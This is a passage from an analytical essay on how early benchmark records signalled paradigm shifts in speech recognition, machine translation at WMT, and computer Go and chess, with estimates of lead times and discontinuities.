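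People in the industry mostly defended their existing technology. Jeff Foley of Nuance, which sold Dragon's dictation software, replied in a comment that kmaclean (2010) copied to a speech recognition forum. He said an accuracy figure means little unless you specify the task, and he credited hidden Markov models with making the software possible. Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, made a similar point about accuracy in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He also guessed that "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would eventually find a better method. The Toronto group had presented a better method about five months before Fortner's essay, but neither Pieraccini nor Bahner mentioned it.

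Fortner was partly right, since a different method soon overtook Gaussian mixtures. But he based his conclusion on a curve that had stopped, and he expected a solution to require much deeper understanding of language. The deep network instead improved the part of the recogniser that matches sounds to states.

### Switchboard, August 2011

By 2010, Toronto and Microsoft researchers were working on the method together (Mohamed, Yu and Deng, 2010, *Investigation of Full-Sequence Training of Deep Belief Networks for Speech Recognition*). The first success with a large vocabulary came on spoken searches from mobile phones. A deep network trained on 24 hours of these searches got 69.6% of the test sentences completely right, compared with 63.8% for a strong system of the old kind. However, the data was Microsoft's own, so other groups couldn't easily compare their systems with the network.

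Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network with seven hidden layers on 309 hours of calls from Switchboard, a public dataset. They trained a Gaussian-mixture system on the same calls and gave both systems the same language model. On part of NIST's 2003 telephone test, the network's word error rate was 18.5%, about a third lower than the Gaussian-mixture system's 27.4%.

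The 18.5% error rate was far from a record. Seven years earlier, IBM's old-style system had scored 16.1% on the whole 2003 test, while Seide and colleagues used only the easier part, a set of calls known as Fisher. One BBN system had an error rate of 20.3% on the Fisher calls and 28.6% on the Switchboard calls. A chart of the best score each year would therefore have shown nothing new in 2011. Hervé Bourlard had argued in the 1990s that a promising method may raise error rates at first, and the new method did look worse here than the best old system.

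The comparison was unfair to the network, though. IBM had used about seven times as much training speech and had several systems correct each other, while the network made a single pass and didn't adapt to the speaker. Hinton and colleagues compare the network with a combination of old-style systems that adapted to each speaker and were trained on 2,000 hours of speech. That combination had an error rate of 18.6% on the Fisher calls, so the network did just as well with less than a sixth of the data. This second comparison was much more informative than the record for predicting the next few years.

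### Why the small benchmark moved first

Error rates fell on TIMIT first, mainly because experiments on it were quick to run. With a graphics processor, Mohamed and colleagues needed about 13 minutes for each pass through the training data in the second stage of training. TIMIT's training set contains only about three hours of speech, so at the same speed a pass through 309 hours would have taken most of a day. A network needs many passes, and researchers need to try many networks. On TIMIT they could vary the number of layers, the size of each layer and the number of windows, then try the successful designs on the larger tasks.

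The design also needed changes before it worked well on ordinary speech. The 2009 network chose among 183 states, three for each of 61 phones. But a "t" sounds different depending on the phones before and after it, and large recognisers of the old kind already had separate states for these cases. The mobile search and Switchboard networks used such states too, which gave them 761 and 9,304 outputs. Training the layers one at a time had seemed important on TIMIT, but on Switchboard it lowered the error rate by less than one percentage point.

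TIMIT was also convenient for comparing methods, because researchers had already tried so many on it. But Hinton and colleagues warn that improvements on TIMIT often don't carry over to larger vocabularies and messier recordings. They don't say how often, so we can't estimate how many false alarms a reader would have had to accept to catch this shift.

### When the field noticed

NIST held no telephone contest after 2004, so nobody can count how many entrants switched to deep networks each year, and the remaining evidence comes from reviews. Hinton and colleagues published one in November 2012 on behalf of groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. They reported that deep networks had done well against highly tuned Gaussian systems on five large tasks, sometimes beating them by a wide margin. But these groups had developed the method, and they began the review by saying that most current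 systems still used Gaussian mixtures.

Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, treat the change as settled. They describe Gaussian mixtures as typical of the best systems before 2010 and credit deep networks with significantly reducing errors. Baker had co-founded Dragon and Reddy had worked on speech recognition since before 1976, so this was an established view of the field, although Huang worked at Microsoft. The field therefore noticed the change between November 2012 and January 2014.

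Error rates kept falling after that. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, returned to the telephone test from 2000, on which the best single system had had an error rate of 25.4%. To measure human performance, they added the recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription service without telling the transcribers. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected the transcript. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on the Switchboard calls and 11.3% on calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's new system, which combined several kinds of neural network, did slightly better on both.

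Whether this counts as human parity depends on how careful the human transcribers are. Earlier researchers, using a different set of phone calls, found error rates of 4.1 to 4.5% for very careful transcribers and 9.6% for quick ones. More recent benchmarks use more varied speech. Common Voice, for example, has recordings in more than 100 languages. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (April 2026) described it as a harder test than LibriSpeech, which is made from audiobooks, because Common Voice's English speakers have a wider range of accents.

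### Lead time

| | TIMIT | Switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| First signal | December 2009 | August 2011 |
| Date of notice | November 2012 to January 2014 | November 2012 to January 2014 |
| Lead time | About 3 to 4 years | About 1 to 2½ years |

The Switchboard figure is more reliable because phone conversation was one of the field's main goals and the 2011 experiment compared the two methods directly. For TIMIT, the 20.5% result of 2010 would be a safer starting point, and using it shortens the lead time to about two or three years.

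A few specialists recognised the TIMIT signal at the time. Hinton and colleagues say that it led to the larger experiments, and Microsoft researchers had joined in by 2010. Lee and Lee (2011), in *Deep learning of speech features for improved phonetic recognition*, called the 23.0% result remarkable and tried to improve on the design. They all thought the method was worth their time, which is weaker than predicting that it would take over. An outsider would probably have seen just another record, set by a small margin on a small test. By August 2011, an attentive reader could have recognised the signal on Switchboard, but only by comparing systems trained on the same speech, because the best score on the benchmark hadn't changed.

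## Machine translation: two shifts in the annual contests

Machine translation has had a contest every year since 2006, while speech recognition had no official contest on telephone speech after 2004. The translation contest takes place at WMT, which began as a workshop and became a conference in 2016. The dominant method in machine translation has changed twice since the contest began.

The organisers publish new texts, teams submit translations, and people judge them. *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016) reports that each test set that year had about 2,000 to 3,000 sentences from newspapers. Judges saw a sentence, a human reference translation and the output of up to five unnamed systems, then ranked the outputs from best to worst. Each ranking gave up to ten comparisons between pairs of systems. The judges were researchers,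 mostly from the competing teams, and they produced 569,287 comparisons.

The organisers turned these comparisons into scores with TrueSkill, an algorithm that Microsoft designed to rank video-game players. They repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the judgments and declared a tie between systems whose likely ranks overlapped. The judges often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

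The organisers also compute BLEU, an automatic score, but they don't use it for the official ranking. In 2016 the software company PROMT entered a translator that worked from hand-written rules, and the judges ranked it far ahead of the others in English–Russian, scoring it 0.79 against 0.30 for the runner-up. Such systems get much lower ratings from BLEU than from people, because their wording differs from the reference translation. Systems that analyse grammar face the same bias to a lesser degree. Bojar and colleagues conclude that nobody can fairly compare different kinds of system with automatic scores alone. This is a problem for detecting a paradigm shift, because that requires comparing an old kind of system with a new one.

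### Phrase-based translation

Until 2016 most of the leading systems were statistical, and the standard design was phrase-based. Phrase-based systems learned from millions of sentences paired with their translations. A program worked out which words in each pair corresponded, then collected short runs of words that often matched, such as "das Haus" and "the house", and gave each match a probability.

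To translate a new sentence, the system split it into word sequences it had translations for, then tried those translations in different orders. It scored each attempt by combining the translation probabilities, a penalty for reordering and a language model's rating of how natural the result sounded, then chose the attempt with the best score. This worked well when the two languages had similar word order. But the system used little information from outside the sequence it was translating, so it struggled when, for example, a German verb came at the end of a long clause.

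### Neural systems on the WMT test, 2014

Neural networks first helped as a component of the old method. In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues started with Moses, a free phrase-based system that scored 33.3 BLEU on that year's English–French test. Adding a network that measured how well two phrases matched raised the score to 34.5, according to the review *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2017).

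Three months later, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, translated without using phrases. One network read the English sentence word by word and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers. A second network turned those numbers into French, again one word at a time. This scored 34.8, 1.5 points better than a phrase-based system at 33.3. When the network chose among 1,000 candidate translations from the phrase-based system, the score was 36.5, close to the previous best.

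Dzmitry Bahdanau, Cho and Yoshua Bengio published a different design in the same month. A long sentence doesn't fit easily into a fixed-length list of numbers, so their network went back to the source sentence for each word it produced and weighted the source words differently. This method is called attention. On the full English–French test it scored 28.5, well below Moses's 33.3, largely because it could produce only the 30,000 words in its vocabulary. The main score didn't show that the network slightly beat Moses on sentences without unknown words, by 36.2 to 35.6.

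In October 2014, another team published a way to handle rare words. Its system scored 0.5 BLEU above the best phrase-based system on the same test, setting a new best score within two months of the first purely neural results. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes this as perhaps the first success in overtaking the old method. On Switchboard, by contrast, the deep network of 2011 fell well short of the record.

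There were still good reasons to be cautious. Half a BLEU point could easily be luck, and English–French was an unusually favourable case. The two languages have fairly similar word order, and Cho and colleagues list over 1.3 billion French words of translated text, far more than most language pairs had. It wasn't clear that the method would work with less data or with a language such as German.

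### The contests of 2015 and 2016

The September 2015 contest partly answered that question. A neural system from Montreal tied for first place in English–German with a grammar-based statistical system from Edinburgh. The Montreal system had the highest BLEU score, so the judges' ranking of it was, if anything, slightly lower than its BLEU ranking. It did less well on other language pairs.

Later that year, a Stanford neural system won English–German at IWSLT, a separate contest on translating talks. It beat the statistical systems by about five BLEU points, a huge margin by the field's standards. In 2016, Luisa Bentivogli and colleagues analyzed professional translators' corrections to the output of the neural system and three statistical ones. The neural output needed 26% fewer edits than the best statistical output, and had about half as many word-order errors and 70% fewer verb-placement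 errors. BLEU scores had already shown that the neural system was better, but not that it had fixed one of the old method's worst weaknesses, because BLEU can't distinguish a badly placed verb from a harmless change of wording.

By August 2016 the change was obvious in the official rankings. Edinburgh's neural system came first on its own in four of the twelve translation directions:

| Direction | Edinburgh's neural system | Best system that was not purely neural |
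|---|---|---|
| Czech–English | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| English–Czech | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| German–English | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| English–German | 0.49 | 0.29 |

Purely neural systems tied for first in four more directions. In three of the remaining four, no team entered a system it labelled neural. In the fourth, English–Russian, PROMT's rule-based system won.

Few teams had switched to purely neural systems by 2016. Only 14 of that year's 102 submissions were purely neural, and all 14 came from four groups. Some other submissions were hybrids. Philipp Koehn, one of the organisers, wrote in a 2017 textbook chapter that only one purely neural system had entered in 2015, and that almost all entries were neural in 2017. He also recalled that a neural system had won nearly every language pair in 2016, but the official results show fewer wins.

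The 2017 contest was therefore the first in which most entrants used the new method. Entrants submitted their translations in the spring, and the organisers published the results in September. Reviews of the field date the shift to about the same time. *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, published in August 2017, already describes the history of translation as a series of neural systems, and three of the four overviews that Stahlberg later recommended are from that year.

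### Google's switch

Google moved faster than the contest entrants. In September 2016 it announced that Google Translate now used a neural system for Chinese–English, and other languages soon followed. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* says that until then nobody had systematically compared neural translation with a large phrase-based system in commercial use. In Google's own test on simple, isolated sentences, the neural system made about 60% fewer errors.

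The announcement came about six weeks after the 2016 contest, which is far too little time to build such a system. Google also employed Sutskever and his co-authors in 2014, so its researchers knew about the method before the 2016 ranking.

Other teams probably learned from seeing a university group beat commercial services in several translation directions, and they had about nine months to prepare for the next contest. That October, *Is Neural Machine Translation Ready for Deployment?* (Junczys-Dowmunt, Dwojak and Hoang, 2016) compared the two methods in 30 directions, using United Nations documents, and showed that neural translation was now fast enough for everyday use. Slowness had been a reasonable objection to the method, but neither BLEU nor the human ranking measures speed.

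In this first shift, automatic scores moved before human rankings, mainly because any team could compute BLEU on an old WMT test at any time, while human judgments usually had to wait for the yearly contest. Human judges showed that neural translation's lead wasn't an artefact of BLEU, but they weren't needed to discover that it was good. Their check mattered in at least one case. When Google trained its network to raise BLEU directly, BLEU rose but people saw no improvement.

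### General language models, 2023 to 2025

The neural translation systems that won in 2017 learned from sentences paired with translations and could only translate. A general language model learns mainly from ordinary text and translates when asked.

In February 2023, Amr Hendy and colleagues at Microsoft tested three GPT models in 18 translation directions. The models were very competitive for languages with plenty of text but weak for the others. WMT's organisers included OpenAI's GPT-4 in that year's contest, and it was among the best systems on several language pairs. The subtitles of their reports over the following years show how their opinion changed:

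| Year | Subtitle of the organisers' report | Leading general model |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet | GPT-4, among the best on several pairs |
| 2024 | The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first or tied on 9 of 11 pairs |
| 2025 | Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets | Gemini 2.5 Pro, ahead of other systems on 14 of 16 pairs |

In 2025 the organisers were worried mostly about their own test. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that they used a program to predict which documents would be hard to translate and kept the hardest news, speech and social media texts. Even so, the human reference translation was in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. Icelandic was a clear exception, with the human translation scoring 20 points more than Gemini's.

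No team entered any of the three models in the table. The organisers collected the translations themselves, from GPT-4 in 2023 and from 20 language models in 2025. If they had ranked only teams' submissions, the official results would have omitted the winners of 2024 and 2025. A benchmark can easily miss a new method when the method's developers have no interest in competing. This was probably true of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models translated well without having been built for translation.

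The entrants changed too. Of the 33 teams that described their 2025 systems, 30 used a language model and the other three used only the older kind of neural translator. Most of the 30 had trained a language model further in translation, while eight only wrote instructions for an existing one. The sharp division between general models and dedicated translators had therefore started to disappear. Language models fairly clearly replaced the older design, but it is less clear that a general model is better than one adapted for translation.

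Automatic and human rankings of the systems differed in 2025. Shy-hunyuan-MT, a small language model that Tencent had adapted for translation, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair. Human judges rated it considerably lower than the best systems and preferred Gemini. This may be partly because teams optimise for the metrics. Eleven teams generated several translations of each text and used a metric to choose one, which can raise the score more than it improves the translation.

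### The 2026 contest

For 2026, WMT (2026) promised human judgments of nearly all systems and no preliminary automatic ranking. It also started to count failure to follow instructions as a translation error. The instructions might be to use a glossary, change the level of formality or keep a file format intact. These are useful skills, but the older neural translators mostly can't follow instructions at all, so the contest now favours language models by design. The 2023 and 2026 results therefore come from different tasks.

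The organisers' 2026 report has the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale", according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. Like the 2025 subtitle, it is about how to test systems and doesn't mention language models. At least one team still entered a system built from dictionaries and rules, for English and Northern Sámi.

Entrants have also started to use language models for several stages of the work. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had one model write and revise a set of candidate translations, then had language models compare them in pairs and vote for the best.

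Automatic scores put language models far ahead of traditional translation services on the 2026 test. In Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026), Microsoft Translator scored 67 out of 100, Tencent's own translation model scored 86, and Qwen3.8-Max, a general model working without extended reasoning, scored 87. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored highest, at 93 with extended reasoning, but it was also one of the two judges. A different judge gave it 83 and Microsoft Translator 67, so any bias towards its own translations doesn't explain most of the gap.

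These scores don't show whether general models are better than specialised ones. *In the Blind* (2026) found that TranslateGemma, a dedicated translation model, did best on 11 of 16 language pairs, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini. But the translations were scored with MetricX, and Google developed both that metric and TranslateGemma. Language models used as judges may also be biased. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), the judge gave an average rank of 1.3 to machine translations that people had corrected, and 13.3 to translations that people had written from scratch. The corrected versions may have been more polished, or the judge may have been biased towards wording that stayed close to the source. The study had no human ratings to distinguish between these explanations.

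BLEU still ranks translation systems better than one might expect. *Hy-MT3* reports official figures for how well each metric matched human judgements of which 2026 systems were better. A version of BLEU scored 0.885, compared with 0.924 for the best language-model judge and 0.822 for xCOMET XXL, a large network trained to imitate human ratings. Perhaps BLEU did well because few teams now optimise for it. It did much worse than the language-model judges on individual passages, scoring 0.57 compared with up to 0.74.

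### Lead time

It is less clear when the field noticed the second shift. *Salute the Classic* (2024) already stated that language models outperformed traditional approaches, though its experiments found that several old problems remained. Over a year later, the survey *Bridging the Linguistic Divide* (2025) described language models more cautiously, as "poised to fundamentally transform the field". A reasonable range is from November 2024, when the organisers declared the LLM era, to November 2025, by which time nearly every team was using a language model.

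| | Neural translation | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| First signal in papers that used WMT tests | September 2014 | February 2023 |
| First signal in the contest itself | September 2015 | December 2023 |
| Date of notice | Spring to September 2017 | November 2024 to November 2025 |
| Lead time from the papers | About 2½ to 3 years | About 1¾ to 2¾ years |
| Lead time from the contest | About 1½ to 2 years | About 1 to 2 years |

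The second shift probably came with slightly less warning than the first, but the ranges overlap, and choosing a different first signal would reverse the order. In both cases, the earliest warning came from papers that used WMT's tests and reference translations outside the contest, about a year before the shift appeared in the contest's results.

A reader without hindsight could have recognised the first signal by September 2015, when neural translation had beaten the English–French record and tied for first in English–German. A year earlier, the same conclusion would have been a bold guess, because the evidence came from one favourable language pair. Christopher Manning, whose Stanford group built the IWSLT winner, wrote in 2015 that deep learning had hit the main language-technology conferences like a tsunami.

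The second signal was easier to recognise, because by 2023 millions of people could ask a chatbot for a translation and judge the result. The 2023 contest put GPT-4 near the top under human judges, and a reader could have recognised the shift from that result even though the organisers' own subtitle was "Not Quite There Yet". *A Paradigm Shift* (2023) is weaker evidence that specialists had already understood the shift. The paper first appeared in May 2023, but its current version uses results from 2024, so the title may be later too. Those results, which compare a small language model adapted for translation with Google Translate, are also less decisive than the title. The errors add up to 7,619 for the language model and 7,500 for Google. The model was much more consistent in style but mistranslated more often.

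## Chess and Go: rating lists before and after neural networks

Chess and Go programs are rated only on their game results, so a new method can't lose points for its style, as it can under BLEU. Neural networks became the dominant approach in Go between 2014 and 2016, and DeepMind then applied the same approach to chess.

### Measuring Go programs

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu (a beginner) up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and each stone makes up for a difference of roughly one amateur rank.

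Two long records of computer Go are the ranks that programs earned by playing people on the KGS Go Server and Nick Wedd's list, at computer-go.info, of matches between people and programs.

Wedd's list starts with prizes from a Taiwanese foundation for programs that could beat young players, mostly trainee professionals, with smaller and smaller handicaps. A program won with 17 stones in 1991 and another with 11 in 1997, an improvement of about one stone a year, but none ever won with nine. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found roughly the same rate over three decades, though the early figures are mostly guesses. Wedd warns that people could learn a program's weaknesses. In 1998, months after trainees had lost to HandTalk at 11 stones, a 5-kyu amateur who had practised against it gave it 17 stones and won.

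### Monte Carlo tree search

Chess programs look many moves ahead and use a formula to judge the resulting positions. This works badly in Go. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, explain that a Go player can have more than 250 possible moves, compared with about 40 in chess, and that nobody had found a good formula for judging Go positions. Monte Carlo tree search, which researchers developed in 2006, avoids the formula by playing random games:

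1. The program follows promising moves from the current position, but sometimes tries moves it has tested less.
2. When it reaches the end of the moves it has stored, it plays random moves for both sides until the game is over.
3. It adds the win or loss to the statistics of every position along the path.
4. It stores one new position and starts again, often many thousands of times.

The program then usually plays the move with the most wins. A move that won 65,000 of 100,000 random games is a safer choice than one that won 7 of 10, even though its win rate is lower.

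Programs improved quickly after that. These are some of their wins against professionals:

| Date | Program | Professional's rank | Handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | 8 dan | 9 stones |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | 4 dan | 7 stones |
| February 2009 | MoGo | 1 dan | 6 stones |
| August 2011 | Zen | 6 dan | 5 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | 9 dan | 4 stones |

Zen's rank on KGS also rose. It reached 3 dan in August 2010, as the forum user yoyoma reported in *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!* (2010), then 5 dan in June 2011 and 6 dan in March 2012. In a forum poll, *Computers reach 5d on KGS* (2011), 19 of 30 voters expected a program to reach 6 dan within a year, and Zen did so in nine months.

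Then both records stalled. In another poll, held by yoyoma (2012) in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, 22 of 27 voters expected a program to reach 7 dan within two years, but it took almost four. Against professionals, Crazy Stone won with four stones in March 2014 but lost with three in March 2015. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* credits Zen with beating a top professional at three stones in June 2013, but Wedd lists that opponent as 9 dan on the online server Tygem, which isn't a professional rank.

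Results on the small board were much more encouraging. In August 2009 the program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's best players, in an even game on a 9-by-9 board. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had worked on Fuego, admitted in July 2014 that progress on the full board had slowed. They still expected programs using random games and some added Go knowledge to reach the level of the best players eventually, and their article doesn't mention neural networks.

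### The networks of December 2014

Five months later, two groups published networks that predicted an expert's next move from the position on the board. The network in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) correctly predicted 41.1% of moves in one set of games and 44.4% in another. Earlier move predictors had played poorly on their own, but this one consistently beat GNU Go, a traditional program, and won some games against Fuego. Clark and Storkey suggested that pattern recognition might be what programs lacked to catch up with people, because it could discard most possible moves before the search began.

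The 12-layer network in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) predicted 55% of moves, compared with 35% to 39% for some of the strongest programs. One of the researchers, an amateur 6-dan player, predicted 52% on a sample of positions. The network won 97% of its games against GNU Go without looking ahead, while a small three-layer version won 3.4%.

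The network did less well against programs that used tree search. It won 47% of its games against Pachi, a strong free program, when Pachi played 10,000 random games per move, but only 11% when Pachi played 100,000. Anyone looking only at playing strength would have concluded that tree search was still well ahead.

But Maddison and colleagues also combined their network with tree search, and the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games. Under the Elo formula, the network's 11% score against Pachi at the higher setting puts it roughly 360 points below Pachi, and the 87% puts the combination roughly 330 points above the network. So the combination was probably only about 30 points weaker than Pachi, although Elo differences don't always add up across different kinds of program. The network also predicted moves in its training games no better than in new ones, which the researchers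 took as a sign that a bigger network could do better.

In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) at Facebook soon improved considerably on the DeepMind network by training a network to predict the next three moves instead of one. It predicted the next move only about two percentage points more accurately, but won 73% of its games against Pachi at the higher setting. It held a rank of 3 dan on KGS without search and 5 dan with tree search, the latter about level with Zen and Crazy Stone. The version with tree search came third in a KGS tournament in January 2016.

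### AlphaGo

By then DeepMind had a much stronger program, AlphaGo, which used one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained the first network on human games and improved it through games against itself. AlphaGo's tree search concentrated on the suggested moves and judged positions by combining the second network's estimate with the results of trial games.

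In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, 5–0 in a private match. It also won 494 of 495 games against other programs, according to Scientific American. DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result on 27 January 2016. The next day Zen, another Go program, finally reached 7 dan on KGS, which yoyoma said would otherwise have been the biggest news in computer Go for four years.

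Many people still doubted that AlphaGo could beat a top professional. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* notes that commentators stressed the gap in skill between Fan and Lee, a 9-dan professional and one of the world's best players. Schaeffer, who had written hopefully about random games, expected Lee to win. AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1 in March 2016.

### What the experts had predicted

Feng-hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, wrote in 2007 that a machine could reach world-champion level at Go within ten years. AlphaGo did so nine years later. Hsu had expected faster hardware and the kind of search that had worked in chess to solve the problem, but AlphaGo also relied on neural networks.

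Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, told Wired in 2014 that a win without a handicap was "maybe ten years" away, though he added that he didn't like making predictions (quoted in infoproc, 2014). Programs then needed about four stones against top professionals, so closing the gap in ten years meant gaining 0.4 stones a year, less than half the long-run rate. Coulom seems to have given more weight to the recent slowdown than to the long-run trend, and his guess was about eight years too late.

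The 2016 survey of AI researchers by Grace and others, which people often cite as a third example, doesn't show what researchers had expected before AlphaGo. The question about Go mentioned AlphaGo by name, and the median answer of about 18 years was for AI to beat the best players after training on only as many games as a human plays in a lifetime.

### Extrapolating the trend from 2014

Could someone have made a better prediction than Coulom's from the handicap record alone? In March 2014, the best programs were winning some games against 9-dan professionals with four stones. The answer depends on which part of the record the reader used:

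| Data | Stones gained per year | Predicted date of an even game |
|---|---|---|
| August 2008 to March 2014 | 5 ÷ 5.6 = 0.9 | 4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.5 years later, or autumn 2018 |
| Grace's long-run trend | 1 | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 years later, or March 2018 |
| August 2008 to March 2012, continued from March 2012 | 5 ÷ 3.6 = 1.4 | 4 ÷ 1.4 = 2.9 years later, or early 2015 |
| March 2012 to March 2014 | 0 | Never |

AlphaGo's win over Lee came about two years before the date projected from the long-run trend, which is quite close given such rough data. Organisers chose the handicaps, the professionals may not have taken exhibition games seriously, and a single game is weak evidence of strength. Extrapolating from the two-year plateau gave the worst prediction, even though it was the most recent data.

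A reader who extrapolated from the handicap games up to March 2014 could have got the date of Lee's defeat nearly right while expecting an improved version of Zen to beat him. Nothing in those games suggested that neural networks would replace random trial games.

### Was AlphaGo a discontinuity?

In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere quotes AI Impacts as saying that recent Go programs are particularly important to check, after adjusting for hardware. But Go isn't among the case studies that AI Impacts listed in 2020.

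On the handicap record, the discontinuity (the jump measured in years of earlier progress) is about zero. Programs first beat a 9-dan professional with four stones in March 2012, and AlphaGo won without a handicap exactly four years later. The old trend of one stone a year would have produced the same gain in that time. This measure can't detect a jump that makes up for an earlier plateau, as this one did.

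The jump looks much larger compared with the other programs of 2015. A single-machine version of AlphaGo gave its rivals a four-stone handicap and still won 86% of its games against Zen and 77% against Crazy Stone. Its lead of more than four stones equals over four years of progress at the long-run rate.

Better hardware explains some of this lead. For the match against Fan, AlphaGo used 1,202 processors as well as graphics processors, while Zen ran on a server with about 20 cores. In the thread that yoyoma started, one commenter thought ten times the computing power might be worth a stone or two. In DeepMind's more direct test, the version on many machines beat the single-machine version in 77% of games, a difference of about 210 Elo points. But the single-machine version was already more than four stones stronger than its rivals. It did use eight graphics processors, and there is no agreed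 way to convert those into an equivalent number of ordinary processors for a program such as Zen.

Spending is harder to adjust for. Grace found that individuals, pairs or university groups had written most Go programs, while DeepMind's 2016 AlphaGo paper had 20 authors. It is therefore plausible that extra spending would explain much of the jump, as Christiano argues. But nobody seems to have measured the earlier trend in strength per dollar, so we can't calculate how large the discontinuity would be on that scale.

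Zen's later progress suggests that the new method mattered a great deal even without DeepMind's resources. In March 2015 Cho Chikun, a 9-dan professional, gave Crazy Stone a three-stone handicap and won. In November 2016 he lost one of three even games to Zen, which by then used neural networks and ran on one machine with 44 cores and four graphics cards. That is a gain of about three stones in 20 months, although Zen's team could copy ideas that DeepMind had paid to discover.

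### The chess lists before AlphaZero

Chess has more exact records. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) has published ratings since 1984, based on games played at tournament speed on standard hardware. A second group of volunteers has run the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) since the mid-2000s, adjusting thinking time so that results from different computers are comparable.

The best SSDF rating rose by about 50 Elo points a year from 1985 to 2007, according to Grace. At that rate, each year's best program would have scored about 57% against the previous year's. Grace roughly estimates that faster hardware produced half of the gain. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes between 49% and 94% of progress in five fields, including chess and Go, to computing power. But software clearly mattered too. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* estimates that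 Stockfish 8, a 2016 program, would have a rating of about 3,000 on a 1997 home computer and could match world champion Garry Kasparov on one from 1994.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable jump on the SSDF list up to 2018. It came in 2008 and equaled about four years of progress at the previous rate. SSDF had just switched to faster computers, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points, and a new version of the program Rybka took the lead at the same time. CCRL ratings also jumped, without a change of hardware, so Rybka itself had improved.

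After 2008 the best SSDF rating hardly moved for about five years. Neither this plateau nor the jump before it signalled a paradigm shift, though a reader looking for one could have mistaken either for a sign. Rybka evaluated positions with hand-written rules, and so did Stockfish and Komodo, the programs that later pushed the top rating up again.

The one weak sign of the new method was Giraffe, a chess program written in 2015 by Matthew Lai, a master's student in London. It taught itself to judge positions with a neural network and played at about the level of an International Master, hundreds of rating points below the best programs. Lai later joined DeepMind and worked on AlphaZero. A careful reader of the rating lists could have noticed Giraffe, but its rating showed no rising trend to extrapolate.

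### AlphaZero and the hardware dispute

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from their rules alone, by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compares it with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish scored a position by adding up points for features such as extra pieces, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero's network took in the whole position and estimated the likely result and the probability of each move. AlphaZero used these estimates in a tree search without random trial games. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

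AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but DeepMind used 5,000 of its specialised chips (TPUs) to generate the practice games. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. A draw counts as half a win, so it scored 64%, which is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.64 ÷ 0.36), or about 100 Elo points. At the normal rate of 50 points a year, that is two years of progress. Stockfish 8 was already a year old, so AlphaZero was only about one year ahead of the trend.

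Silver and colleagues point out that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in chess. In shogi, AlphaZero scored 91% against the champion program Elmo, a difference of about 400 Elo points. The chess rating may therefore understate how much the new method improved play.

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, said the match conditions had been unfair. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, far too little for its 64 threads. Both programs had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time for difficult positions. It also ran on ordinary processors, while AlphaZero had four TPUs. These objections mattered because the margin was only 100 points. According to the estimates Grace collected, doubling the speed of a chess program's processor adds up to about 60 points, so a fourfold advantage could account for the whole gap.

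DeepMind replied with a longer match, published in Science in December 2018. Each program now had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory. These conditions addressed the complaints about time and memory but not the one about processors, because neither program could run well on the other's hardware. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. Its score was 57%, equivalent to a lead of about 52 rating points. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish. The rematch made it hard to doubt that AlphaZero was stronger, but it halved the measured lead to about one year of normal progress.

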